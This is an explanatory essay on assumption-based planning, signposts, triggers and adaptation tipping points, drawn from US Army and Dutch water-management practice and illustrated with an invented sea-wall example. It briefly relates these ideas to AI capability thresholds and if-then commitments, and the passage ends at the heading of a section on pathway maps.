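# Signposts, assumption-based planning and adaptation tipping points, and their use in AI safety planning

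## Plans that state in advance when they should change

An adaptive plan fixes the first actions, prepares later options and states what evidence should lead planners to use them. Armies and water authorities draw up such plans when they have to commit money now and cannot tell which of several very different futures they will face. One of the two main methods is assumption-based planning, which analysts at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The other, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, came out of Dutch water management two decades later. People who plan for the dangers of advanced AI have a related difficulty, but the evidence behind their plans can change within months, and it is unclear how much of the older methods they can adopt.

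In *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), planners take an existing plan, look for assumptions under it that could fail, and prepare for the failure. The Army had been extrapolating trends up to thirty years ahead, which became hard to defend after the Soviet empire collapsed. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), planners start with objectives and a list of possible actions, then ask how long each action will keep meeting the objectives and what could replace it afterwards. The Dutch method is partly descended from the American one, because it merges two earlier approaches, one of which has its roots in assumption-based planning. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

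Both methods share the idea that planners should take the actions needed now and watch for changes that call for a new decision, according to Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*. The idea predates both methods. Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) trace it to John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments, and to David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people who cannot foresee the side effects of a new technology should make decisions they can later correct.

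### Deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year but can use statistics to estimate fairly well how many will. Statistical methods cannot handle deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes the system, what probabilities to give its key quantities, or how to value the possible outcomes. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) takes this definition from Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who published it in 2003.

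A minister who has to answer to two confident experts still faces deep uncertainty if their probabilities are far apart and nothing available now would settle the matter. Disagreement about values can have the same effect. A town may know exactly how high the sea will be in fifty years and still be unable to agree whether keeping the high street dry is worth losing the beach.

Walker grades uncertainty in four levels. At the first, an analyst admits some doubt but does not measure it, and perhaps varies a model's inputs slightly to see what happens. At the second, the analyst can give a forecast with a confidence interval. At the third, the analyst can list several plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. At the fourth, the analyst knows only that they do not know. Walker uses "deep" only for the fourth level, although the definition he quotes seems to cover the third as well.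 The wider reading is more useful here, because a planner at the third level already has to work without a best forecast.

More research now will not remove this sort of uncertainty, which Walker describes as unknowable at present but likely to shrink as events unfold. The case for adaptive planning depends on that shrinking, because monitoring would be pointless if planners could never learn anything useful from it.

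Deep uncertainty can also affect near-term plans. Dewar and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about means from uncertainty about ends. For most of forty years, American planners could assume that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another ten or twenty years, so they argued mostly about how to meet it. They became unsure what the Army was for only when they planned about twenty-five years or more ahead. After the Soviet collapse, the Army's purpose became uncertain in the near term too, and a method that RAND had built for thirty-year plans began to look useful for much shorter ones.

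### One forecast, many futures, or a plan that changes

Planners have traditionally dealt with uncertainty by extrapolating trends, picking the most likely future and choosing the plan that performs best in it. If the forecast is right, no other plan will do better, but Walker notes that performance can fall off quickly when events depart even slightly from the forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that where surprises are certain to come, advice based on prediction can undermine trust in the experts who gave it.

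Dewar and colleagues at RAND consider trend-based planning a good foundation when the most likely future has, say, an even chance or better of coming about. Their objection applies to very uncertain times, when even the most likely future is improbable and a different one will probably occur.

A second response is to look for a robust plan, meaning one fixed plan that gives acceptable results across many plausible futures. It gives up some performance in the expected case in exchange for protection in the others. Like the first response, it fails if the future lies outside the set that the planners considered. Its extreme form is a plan for the worst case, which Walker expects to be very costly and possibly ineffective too, since the surprise may be something nobody had listed. Dewar and colleagues make the more practical objection that worst-case planners lump every danger together, so when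 one danger recedes, nobody can tell which precautions to drop.

In an adaptive plan, the planners commit to modest first steps and keep later ones open. Other organisations also adapt, but usually in a hurry, and Walker points out that they have rarely prepared the change beforehand. Preparation saves time because the studies, land or budget are ready when needed. It also lets the parties agree on what would justify changing course before any of them knows whom the change will hurt.

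Adaptive plans require monitoring, perhaps for decades, and spending on options that the organisation may never use. They also work only where a warning arrives early enough to act on. A more expensive fixed defence may be better against a danger that gives no warning and that no one can deal with quickly once it has arrived. Most advocates of adaptive plans helped develop the methods, and their arguments establish that fixed plans can fail, but not how often adaptive plans do better.

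### A town behind a sea wall

This section uses an invented example to define its terms. The council of a small coastal town has promised residents that the sea will flood the streets no more than once a century on average. Its engineers advise that the present sea wall will limit flooding to that level until the sea rises 40 centimetres relative to the land. The council is planning for the next sixty years and decides to leave the wall as it is.

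That decision assumes that the sea will rise by less than 40 centimetres in sixty years. An *assumption* is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. This one is *load-bearing*, meaning that its failure would force a significant change in the plan. (Dewar and colleagues usually write "important" for this.) The council may also believe that holidaymakers will keep coming, but that belief is not load-bearing in this plan, because the wall would stay as it is if they stopped. The assumption about the sea is also *vulnerable*, because plausible events, such as faster melting of the polar ice, could overturn it within the planning period. An assumption can have one of these properties without the other. The wall would be useless if the bedrock beneath it gave way, but if the geologists see no plausible way for that to happen in sixty years, the council can leave the assumption that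 the bedrock will hold off the list.

The council checks this assumption by reading a tide gauge in the harbour. The sea level at the gauge is its *signpost*, something planners track to learn whether a plan's assumptions or conditions for success still hold. The council decides that it will start work on a higher wall when the gauge shows a rise of 20 centimetres. That rise is the *trigger*, the signpost value at which a prepared action or a review of the plan begins.

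The 40-centimetre mark is the *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which a current action no longer meets the plan's stated objectives. Despite the name, passing it need not be catastrophic, sudden or irreversible. The streets may be dry on the day the sea passes the mark, but the wall no longer offers the protection that the council promised. The tipping point therefore depends on the promised level of protection as much as on the sea level. If residents came to accept a flood every fifty years, the same wall would serve for longer. A tipping point also has no fixed date, because a fast rise would bring it sooner than a slow one.

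The trigger is set well below the tipping point to allow for *lead time*, the time needed to detect a change, decide on a response and carry it out. A higher wall takes years of surveys, permits, borrowing and building. If the council waited for 40 centimetres before starting, the town would be below its own standard until the wall was finished.

In the meantime, the council can take two kinds of action. Suppose the land under the town is sinking because local farms pump out groundwater, so the sea rises faster relative to the streets. Banning the pumping would be a *shaping action*, which an organisation takes now to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if it prefers that. The council could also buy the strip of land behind the wall to leave room for a wider, higher one. This would be a *hedging action*, which prepares for an assumption to fail without trying to prevent the failure.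 Dewar and colleagues give the example of clearing a space indoors in case it rains on a picnic.

A higher wall will also have a tipping point. Once the wall reaches it, the council might build a barrier across the harbour mouth or move the lowest streets uphill. A *pathway* is a sequence of actions like this, in which each takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. Dutch planners draw the alternative pathways as routes on a map.

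Planners use these words in different ways. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". In the town, their signpost would be the sea reaching 20 centimetres. The Dutch authors call what planners track the signpost and its critical value the trigger. New Zealand planners add a stage before the trigger. *Coastal hazards and climate change guidance* (Lawrence and Bell, 2024), written for the country's environment ministry, defines "early signals" as warnings and "triggers" as decision points. In a memorandum for a district council there, the engineering firm Jacobs says that officials should start considering early talks with the community at the signal and must go ahead with the change at the trigger. The town might treat 10 centimetres as a signal and hold its first public meeting then. Below, "signpost"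 has the Dutch meaning except where the RAND authors are describing their own work.

AI safety planning has similar terms. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have named safeguards in place if an AI system shows a named capability. On a literal reading, the named capability is closer to the town's tipping point than to its trigger, because the safeguards must be ready by the time the capability appears, so work on them has to start earlier. A possible signpost is the *time horizon* published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

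### Why the methods are hard to test

Suppose the town follows its plan and stays dry for sixty years. The plan may be the reason, or the sea may have risen so slowly that a council with no plan would have done just as well. To find out which, we would want to compare the town with another that had the same coast and storms but a different plan.

Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in their 1993 report that planning methods are hard to validate. "Nothing done in the short term can 'prove' the efficacy of a planning methodology", they wrote, and following a plan over the years helps only if a competing plan runs in parallel. They used a less demanding test, whether planners find the method useful, and reported that it had passed, since planners in the Army's doctrine and personnel communities had used it and the materiel and intelligence communities were studying it. This is weak evidence, because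 planners can like a method for bringing some order to a meeting, and because the people who judged this method had also invented it.

Twenty years later, Haasnoot and colleagues quoted that passage and replied that controlled real-world trials are not the only source of evidence. Other design disciplines use several kinds, and planning research can likewise draw on planning practice, theory, and "virtual worlds" that stand in for the world of practice.

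Simulations partly make up for the lack of a second town to compare against. A computer can run the same river delta through the same storms under two different plans, thousands of times if needed. The results describe the model, though, and modellers can only include surprises they have thought of. Putting a plan into practice tests it against real surprises, budgets and elections, but this is slow and produces only one history at a time. Theory can show that a plan's trigger leaves too little time to act, but not whether the council will do as it promised when the gauge reaches 20 centimetres.

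In the same paper, Haasnoot and colleagues ran a trial on the IJsselmeer lake area in the Netherlands that was modest by this standard, and they called it a first tentative test. They used expert knowledge, earlier studies and preliminary model results to estimate how long each action would last, and assumed for simplicity that climate and society would change at a steady rate.

No single kind of evidence can settle whether these methods work, so the sections below cover, in turn, the logic of the two methods and their timing, simulations, flood and coastal plans in use, and expert judgement and crisis exercises. Later sections examine AI companies' capability thresholds and try the methods on a published AI safety plan.

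## Assumption-based planning: the five steps

In the late 1980s the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran a planning exercise, Army 21, to work out how the Army might have to fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners extrapolated trends into a most likely future, usually with a few variations, and planned for that. Ben-Horin and Schwarz's critical review for RAND, *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, called projections 30 to 40 years ahead "necessarily highly speculative".

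Dewar and colleagues began looking for an alternative in 1987. Even the most likely future 30 years ahead may be improbable. A company may accept such odds because a successful gamble pays well. Dewar and colleagues thought them unacceptable in national security and designed their method to help planners look for everything that could go wrong.

The method starts from the plan instead of the outside world. Planners can't know what the world will be like in 30 years, but they can find out what a plan depends on by reading its documents and questioning the people who wrote them. They identify the plan's assumptions, pick out those that are load-bearing and vulnerable, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each. The last three steps need only the results of the first two, so planners can do them in any order or stop early.

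### Why the method needs an existing plan

In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2002) writes that assumption-based planning (ABP) is no use for planning from scratch. It deliberately leaves out the future in which every assumption holds, which many planners would consider the most likely one. He expects that future to distract them. If nothing important has changed, they have no reason to question the organisation's aims and will spend their time on schedules and equipment. The method therefore does not produce a complete plan, and someone else has to say what the organisation will do if things go as expected.

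The existing plan also has to contain hard choices. Dewar and colleagues once tried the method on a ranked list of every modernisation the Army wanted, drawn up with no limit on cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so they could infer little from it about what the Army expected. Once officials cut the list to fit a budget, it reflected a narrower view of the future, and the RAND team considered it ready for the method.

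Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had a related problem with Force XXI, the Army's later process for redesigning itself for the next century. The plan was still incomplete, so they added a step to try to connect its assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. Anyone applying the method to an AI safety plan, as a later section does, should first check whether the plan contains any choices.

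### Finding the assumptions

Some assumptions are easy to find because the plan states them. A higher authority may have imposed them, as when planners are told to assume that NATO will exist in 15 years, or the planners may have chosen them, as when they rule out a major nuclear war. Unstated assumptions are harder to find. Sometimes nobody has noticed them, and sometimes everyone knows about them but nobody wants to write them down. Dewar and colleagues put the Army's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years in the second group.

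To find unstated assumptions, the analysts look for statements about what the organisation will do and ask what would have to be true of the world for that to be the right choice. For example, a decision to stress offensive operations over defensive ones probably rests on some belief about future enemies or battlefields. The analysts learn less from a promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality, because any army would want that. They also read speeches, testimony and the studies that came before the plan, and listen to what people say in meetings.

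For Army 21, the RAND team examined AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept for Army doctrine about 15 years ahead. They took September 1990 as their cut-off date, read the documents and interviewed the officers who had developed the concept. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit.

*The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, a chapter of Dewar's 2002 book, describes other ways in which assumptions escape notice. An organisation may have stated an assumption years ago, then forgotten it because the plan succeeded and became routine. Planning can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. Its planners studied the competitor carefully, but their plan now depends on equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which was part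 of the original problem. He recommends giving the list of load-bearing assumptions to people who did not write the plan, with a note that these are all the planners could think of, because newcomers will often add something obvious.

In *Tomorrow's Army*, the historian and Army officer Echevarria (1998) doubts that organisations can identify their own assumptions well, because people find them only as far as they are willing to criticise themselves. Outside analysts can partly help. In Army 21, though, the concept's own developers had accepted the final list, and people seeking consensus could easily drop the most uncomfortable items. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption, but expect the list to improve as the organisation repeats the exercise. That is reasonable for an army that will still be planning in ten years, but less reassuring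 for anyone who has to get an important decision right the first time.

### Choosing the assumptions that matter

Planners test each assumption by supposing that it is false. The Army's concept assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. If it had to fight alone, its operations would stay much the same, so this assumption was not load-bearing, even though the Army had spent heavily on preparing for such alliances. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would be in serious trouble if they were not. Dewar and colleagues published a sample of the 23 assumptions and judged that only the implicit ones in the sample were arguably load-bearing. If that is typical, an organisation that checks only its written assumptions will miss the ones that could do the most harm if they proved false.

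Planners then ask which of these assumptions could fail within the planning period. They need a fixed period because any assumption will fail eventually. They collect what RAND calls *elements of change*, which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly arise within the period and have some bearing on the organisation. People often misjudge whether a change has any bearing on them. According to RAND, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but decided that it had little to do with their profession.

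One assumption can fail in several ways. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An enemy might have overrun Europe, the Europeans might have asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home might have forced a withdrawal. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which the authors say planners would not have picked as the most plausible of these changes. They therefore advise against shortening the list early. If it becomes unmanageable, planners and the organisation's leaders should together drop the items with the lowest risk. Risk here is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by its probability of failing.

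For Army 21, the team collected elements of change with a *Delphi* survey, a method of consulting experts in several rounds that RAND had devised to keep one dominant person from swaying the group. The experts had to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, none of which could depend on the answer to an earlier one, and then had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting.

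The team wanted only to know what the experts would ask, so nobody answered these questions. Someone who asks whether the United Nations now has a serious military force evidently thinks that it might. The team withheld all news of the intervening years, hoping to stop participants from extrapolating current events. In the first round, each expert wrote questions alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and wrote ten new ones. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the way the Army fights.

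Sixteen people started the survey and 14 finished it. All worked at RAND, though almost half were serving Army officers on fellowships there. The authors acknowledged that the sample was small and came from one institution. They also had no systematic procedure for then matching the questions to the assumptions they would overturn. The people who had run the survey and those who had listed the assumptions settled on four pairs through discussion.

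| Assumption in the Army's concept | Survey question that challenged it | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? | Can the United Nations enforce its decisions militarily? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation's military threaten the United States or its policies? | Is there a rival military superpower? |
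| The new doctrine will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? | Are there severe threats to the global environment? |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

All the team's later work depended on this choice. Different analysts might have chosen other pairs from the same material, and the authors do not report trying to repeat the exercise with another group.

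### Signposts that are clear and hard to fake

The Training and Doctrine Command then held a three-day workshop, where participants developed each pair into a fictional world in which the assumption had already failed. They looked for signposts that would show the real world was moving in that direction. Dewar and colleagues set two tests for a signpost. It should be unambiguous, so that observers can agree on what it means, and genuine, which in practice means hard to misrepresent. For example, an enemy can send false messages, and a buyer can falsely claim that an offer is final.

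Two of the four worlds were mainly technological and two mainly political. In one of the technological worlds, other countries had acquired ways to defeat American long-range weapons, which relied on precision guidance and stealth. The participants had little trouble finding signposts for this: demonstrations of technology that countered either one, the first military units equipped with it, and its spread between countries. The time between a demonstration and a working system is fairly well known, so the Army could roughly estimate how quickly the assumption would weaken. But the first sign might be a battle in which the weapons failed. Such surprises do happen, as with the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so the authors recommended some hedging at once.

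Signposts for the political worlds were harder to find. In one of these worlds, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. An obvious sign would be the UN intervening to make peace in a conflict, which no one would have much reason to fake. But the team doubted that one such intervention, or even seven in a row, would prove much. When UN troops went to Croatia, the team counted it as some evidence, but not clear evidence, because that war was a struggle within a country. The participants also considered signs that the Army was turning towards problems at home, such as a failing economy, violent unrest or a debate about national service. Despite a concerted effort, they found no single event that would clearly show this world had arrived. The team's answer was to treat each event as evidence for or against the assumption and to use judgement about when the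 evidence was strong enough.

That is sensible, but it defeats much of the purpose of a signpost, because officials who have to weigh the evidence again each time can also argue each time about whether to act.

Echevarria argues that technological signposts can be just as unclear when technology changes fast. Around 1900, American firms produced more than 3,000 makes of car with petrol, electric or steam engines. Steam seemed the most promising and petrol the least. Military theorists had a similar problem when they studied the wars before 1914. They assumed that well-directed fire could get attackers across the killing ground in front of modern rifles and machine guns. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese attacks succeeded when they had enough artillery and machine-gun support, so the assumption seemed sound, and it still did several weeks into the First World War. Some of the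 evidence was also false, because the arms dealer Basil Zaharoff used lies, bribery and sabotage to wreck European trials of the Maxim machine gun.

Both accounts can be right. The workshop participants knew which two technologies their weapons relied on, so they knew which countermeasures to look for. Echevarria's examples come from a period when many technologies were changing together and small improvements in one altered the value of others. A technological signpost is probably clear only to people who already know which technology matters, and planners often do not know this in a technology's early years.

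Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost. The people who write a plan are often badly placed to do this. For example, Army doctrine writers depend on assumptions about foreign weapons, but intelligence or technology specialists are more likely to notice when those weapons change. Planners should name a suitable monitor, check that the monitoring is feasible and leave out signs that are irrelevant to the assumption. Planners who worry that the Army will spend its time cleaning up after disasters need to know that a nuclear accident is plausible, but they need not monitor reactors as an engineer would.

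### Shaping what the organisation can control

Planners must decide whether they want an assumption to hold before they can define a shaping action. The workshop participants did not always find this easy, but they disliked the world in which American long-range weapons had stopped working. The main action against it was for the Army to fund research on countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth, and on ways to defeat those countermeasures. The paper acknowledges that this is fairly obvious, but says the exercise added a reason to give it priority by showing how far the new doctrine depended on that one technological lead.

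In the political world, the Army controlled very little, so shaping actions were harder to define. The participants also preferred this world to the present one, even though it gave the Army a smaller part in keeping order abroad. Shaping actions here would therefore have helped make the assumption fail. A planner who treats every assumption as something to defend would not have considered such actions.

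An organisation cannot take every action at once, so planners compare how much warning they expect with how long an action takes. They use a simple decision tree, which the section on the timing of triggers explains.

### Hedging by planning for a failure that has not happened

Planners can define a shaping action without thinking much about the world they want to avoid. Picnickers who could stop the rain, for example, would not need to imagine it in detail. Defining a hedging action does require imagining that world, which is why Dewar and colleagues say that hedging requires replanning. Planners temporarily treat a failure that is only plausible as certain, plan for it, and work back to the actions that would keep the new plan possible. The picnickers would have to imagine that the rain has started, decide what they would do, and ask which parts of that response they must prepare beforehand.

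In the workshop, the group whose scenario had the UN as policeman imagined the UN using the American navy and air force but relying on regional armies for land combat. The US Army had lost most of its overseas work and was busy at home with drugs, civil disorder, border policing and training. The group redesigned the Army in three parts: a combat force of three to five divisions that could still fight abroad, a large body of reservists for domestic assistance and training programmes, and some full-time soldiers to train and maintain the National Guard and Reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The group chose its hedging actions only after working out this new Army and the steps needed to reach it. Had it started by asking what to do about a stronger UN, it would have had little to work from.

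This is the most laborious of the five steps, and the one that Dewar and colleagues say an organisation can skip, at greater risk, if it is short of time. To keep the work manageable, they tell planners to consider one failed assumption at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, too many for any planning staff to prepare for. They allow exceptions where a combination clearly matters, but the rule is still a weak point because one event can break several assumptions at once. Their example is the break-up of the Soviet Union, whose early signs would have cast doubt on assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO.

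Hedging can also make the failure more likely. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, but hedging by backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack. The authors therefore say that an organisation may need to keep some hedges secret or delay them until its shaping actions are clearly not working.

### Shell and the Troll gas field

Dewar and colleagues took their main commercial example from a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz about planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the offshore Troll field. The investment was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay at the level they had held for nearly ten years. An informal European agreement to leave no more than 35 per cent of the market open to the Soviet Union helped support that price. If relations between the Soviet Union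 and the West improved, the agreement might lapse and cheap Soviet gas could flood the market.

Shell's planners wrote a scenario, the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and politics, opened up to the West and gained freer access to the European market. They then listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. That appointment was a much clearer political signpost than any the Army workshop had found, perhaps because Shell's planners had worked out how the change would come about and who would have to carry it out.

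Shell hedged before the signpost appeared. It worked harder to reduce the platform's cost and, unlike its competitors, avoided overinvesting in new oil fields or buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell had also begun to design an oil-trading system, which normally takes years, and had it running by the time prices collapsed.

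The example supports the idea of hedging better than it supports the scenario. In 1993 the RAND authors still wrote that the 35 per cent limit would probably fall, so Shell's hedges had paid off before the change in the gas market that the scenario described. A hedge against low prices can be useful whatever causes them. But Shell made these decisions before assumption-based planning existed, and the story is second-hand. Schwartz gave no details of how Shell responded once its signpost appeared, and the RAND authors presumed that it had followed its prepared plan.

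### The evidence from Dewar's own applications

By 2002, planners had used the method in all four US military services, at least two foreign militaries, universities, a water district and companies ranging from a small shop to a Fortune 100 firm. Dewar concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, so he argues for its value indirectly, from cases in which it revealed important unstated assumptions. He says a typical application finds at least one or two.

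Dewar gives two examples. In 1987, his team found that proposed Army doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The draft did not say so, and its writers changed it to stress the importance of that lead. In late 2000, the team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, then agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully thought this through, and Dewar says only that it "was not entirely surprised".

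Neither case shows that the method saved a plan. The Army's assumption became more secure after 1987, so the failure that the revised doctrine addressed never happened. The manufacturer's assumption did fail, but too soon for the warning to change much. The cases show that analysts using the method can find a dangerous assumption that experienced planners have overlooked, but not that the method was necessary, since any sceptical outsider might have asked in 2000 what would happen if the boom ended. Dewar also chose the cases himself, from applications that were often confidential, and he doesn't report how many assumptions his team missed. The first case is also a little uncertain, because the 1993 report describes a very similar discovery in a doctrine document of 1990–91, where the unstated assumption was parity in long-range weapons rather than a lead. The two accounts may be different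 recollections of the same finding.

Dewar believes developers of planning methods have a responsibility to discuss their methods' weaknesses rather than leave that to others. His was the only presentation to do so at a 1995 symposium on strategic planning sponsored by the US Air Force. He says that assumption-based planning adds little in stable times, when a plan has few vulnerable assumptions to find. It also cannot identify every way a plan might fail. Dewar and colleagues had already warned that its results depend on the insight and care of the people using it, and that its emphasis on avoiding risk may make it less suitable for businesses, which often have to take risks to succeed.

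Assumption-based planning concentrates on signposts and near-term actions, so it does little to help planners compare the sequences of actions they might need over several decades. Dutch planners built their own method around those sequences, drawing on adaptive policymaking, a descendant of assumption-based planning.

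## Adaptation tipping points and dynamic adaptive policy pathways

In the 1990s, three Dutch ministries planning the country's civil aviation infrastructure needed a way to make policy in a fast-changing field. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) describes the process that analysts developed for them by building on assumption-based planning. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) then presented it as a general approach to public policy, which planners now call adaptive policymaking.

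Whereas the Army's analysts started from somebody else's plan, planners in adaptive policymaking write their own. They state their objectives, define success, list the options and constraints, and assemble a basic plan. They then look for ways it could fail, much as the Army's analysts did, and for opportunities that could improve it.

In assumption-based planning, a signpost warns that an assumption is weakening, but none of the five steps ties a particular response to it. The main addition in adaptive policymaking is that planners set a critical value for each signpost beforehand and prepare the response. They may commission studies, draw up engineering designs, or arrange political support and money, and then keep the results until the signpost reaches that value.

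### Eight kinds of action

Walker divides the actions in such a plan into eight kinds. Planners take four of them when the plan starts and hold the other four until a trigger occurs. The table's examples come from the invented coastal town, whose council is keeping its current sea wall for now.

| Kind of action | When | Purpose | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | At the start | Reduce a harm that is likely | Bring in sand, because the beach in front of the wall will almost certainly narrow |
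| Hedging | At the start | Reduce or spread a risk that is uncertain | Buy the land behind the wall in case the town needs a higher one |
| Seizing | At the start | Use an opportunity that is likely | Apply for a flood-defence grant that the government is about to offer |
| Shaping | At the start | Change outside conditions in the plan's favour | Ban the groundwater pumping that makes the land sink |
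| Defensive | After a trigger | Protect the plan without changing it | Publish inspection results when insurers begin to question the wall |
| Corrective | After a trigger | Adjust the plan | Start on the higher wall when the gauge shows a rise of 20 centimetres |
| Capitalising | After a trigger | Use a new opportunity to improve results | Strengthen the wall when a cheaper building method appears |
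| Reassessment | After a trigger | Rethink a plan whose goals or analysis no longer hold | Reopen the plan when most residents have moved away |

Planners choose between mitigating and hedging according to how sure they are of the harm, and among the triggered actions according to how much of the plan is still sound. A defensive or corrective action is enough as long as the original objectives stand. Walker reserves reassessment for changes that invalidate the goals or the analysis, including events the planners had not considered. Reassessment need not mean starting from nothing, because the planners keep what they have learned about the objectives and the options.

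A monitoring system is poor at detecting such surprises because it tracks only what somebody thought to list. As a partial remedy, the analysts in the 1997 aviation study advised policymakers to record the limits within which their analysis was valid, and to reassess the policy if events went beyond them. The town's council could record that its engineers had studied sea-level rise only up to one centimetre a year. The tide gauge would then show when the sea was rising faster than that, though it could not detect a danger unrelated to sea level.

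Haasnoot and colleagues found that adaptive policymaking gives planners little practical guidance. It has no explicit procedure for finding vulnerabilities, ordering actions, or deciding whether to hedge against a danger now or watch for it and respond later. The questioning techniques of assumption-based planning can help planners find vulnerabilities. The Dutch researchers used a different idea to order the actions.

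### How much change a policy can bear

Analysts studying climate change usually start with a scenario that projects sea level, rainfall and temperature, calculate the floods and droughts that would follow, and then look for a policy that could cope. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started instead with the existing Dutch policies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They asked how much climate change each policy could withstand before it stopped meeting its objectives. That amount of change is the policy's adaptation tipping point. They then used scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur.

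Working in this order addressed a practical problem. When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, officials had to change regulations and update plans that relied on the old ones. The government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any one set of scenarios.

For the town's sea wall, the 40-centimetre threshold comes from the wall and the council's standard, so only the date needs a forecast. If the sea rises at a constant rate, the time until the tipping point is the threshold divided by the rate. The Dutch scenarios that Haasnoot and colleagues used range from 35 to 85 centimetres of rise by 2100. At 35 centimetres a century, the town would reach its tipping point in about 114 years, long after the council's sixty-year plan has ended. At 85 centimetres a century, it would do so in about 47 years. If scientists revise their projections, the engineers only have to repeat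 the division.

The same would be true of a plan that depended on the abilities of AI systems, if planners knew the level of ability at which existing safeguards stop being enough. A higher estimate of the speed of progress would bring forward the date at which they expected AI systems to reach that level, but it would not change the level itself.

The separation is clearest when one quantity decides whether a policy works. If storms became fiercer as the sea rose, the wall might fail its standard at 30 centimetres. The tipping point would then be a combination of sea level and storm strength, which different scenarios would reach in different ways. Monitoring only the sea would also miss causes outside the climate. In *Assessment of the Netherlands’ Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change*, Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues looked ahead to about 2050 and found that climate change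 would raise flood risk significantly, but that economic development would raise it more.

Kwadijk and colleagues wanted to tell decision-makers which problem would come first and when. They found that climate change was more likely to threaten the supply of fresh water in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding there, which was useful to know in a country that focuses mainly on keeping water out. They also reported that policymakers liked uncertainty expressed as the number of years a strategy would last. Officials may find a range of sea levels hard to use, but they can compare "good for thirty to fifty years" with the life of a sluice.

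*Turning points in climate change adaptation*, by Werners, van Slobbe and colleagues, describes this as a shift from asking what climate change will do to asking whether it will make policies fail. The answer then depends on what people count as failure. *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing on the website of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, treats the choice of threshold as a question of how much change and risk a society is willing to accept. A threshold may be a legal standard or an informal limit, such as what people will pay or the point at which they feel they are losing their cultural identity. The briefing uses "turning point" because many readers associate "tipping point" with a sudden change in nature.

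Researchers have since added the *opportunity tipping point*, at which an action first becomes feasible or attractive, for instance because its price has fallen or a pilot project has succeeded. A barrier across the town's harbour mouth may be unaffordable today but the obvious choice in twenty years. Planners who track only whether present actions are failing could miss that change.

### The ten steps

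Haasnoot and colleagues combined tipping points with adaptive policymaking in a ten-step procedure. Planners first describe the system and its main uncertainties, and define success by turning their objectives into measurable targets. In step 2, they test the current policy against a range of possible futures to see where it would miss those targets. They use *transient scenarios*, which follow developments over time, including natural variation between wet and dry years, instead of describing only an end point such as 2100.

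In step 3, planners collect as many possible actions as they can, and in step 4 they test each one against the same futures. The test gives every action a *sell-by date*, which is when it reaches its tipping point in a particular scenario. This date only has to be roughly right. It is enough to know, for example, that an action will last about 50 years on average, 40 at the least and 60 at the most. Planners then discard the ineffective actions and check whether the remaining ones create new problems.

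In step 5, planners assemble pathways from the remaining actions. They discard sequences in which one action rules out another or the order makes no sense, and put the rest on a map. In step 6, they choose a few preferred pathways, ideally two to four that suit people with different values.

The later steps come from adaptive policymaking. In step 7, planners protect the preferred pathways with corrective, defensive and capitalising actions, and choose signposts and triggers for them. In step 8, they write the plan, which lists the actions to take now, the preparations that keep later options open, and what to monitor. They carry out the first actions in step 9 and begin monitoring in step 10.

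Without these later steps, a pathway map would show planners which actions could follow one another, but not how to turn those sequences into a plan an authority can carry out.

### Reading a pathway map

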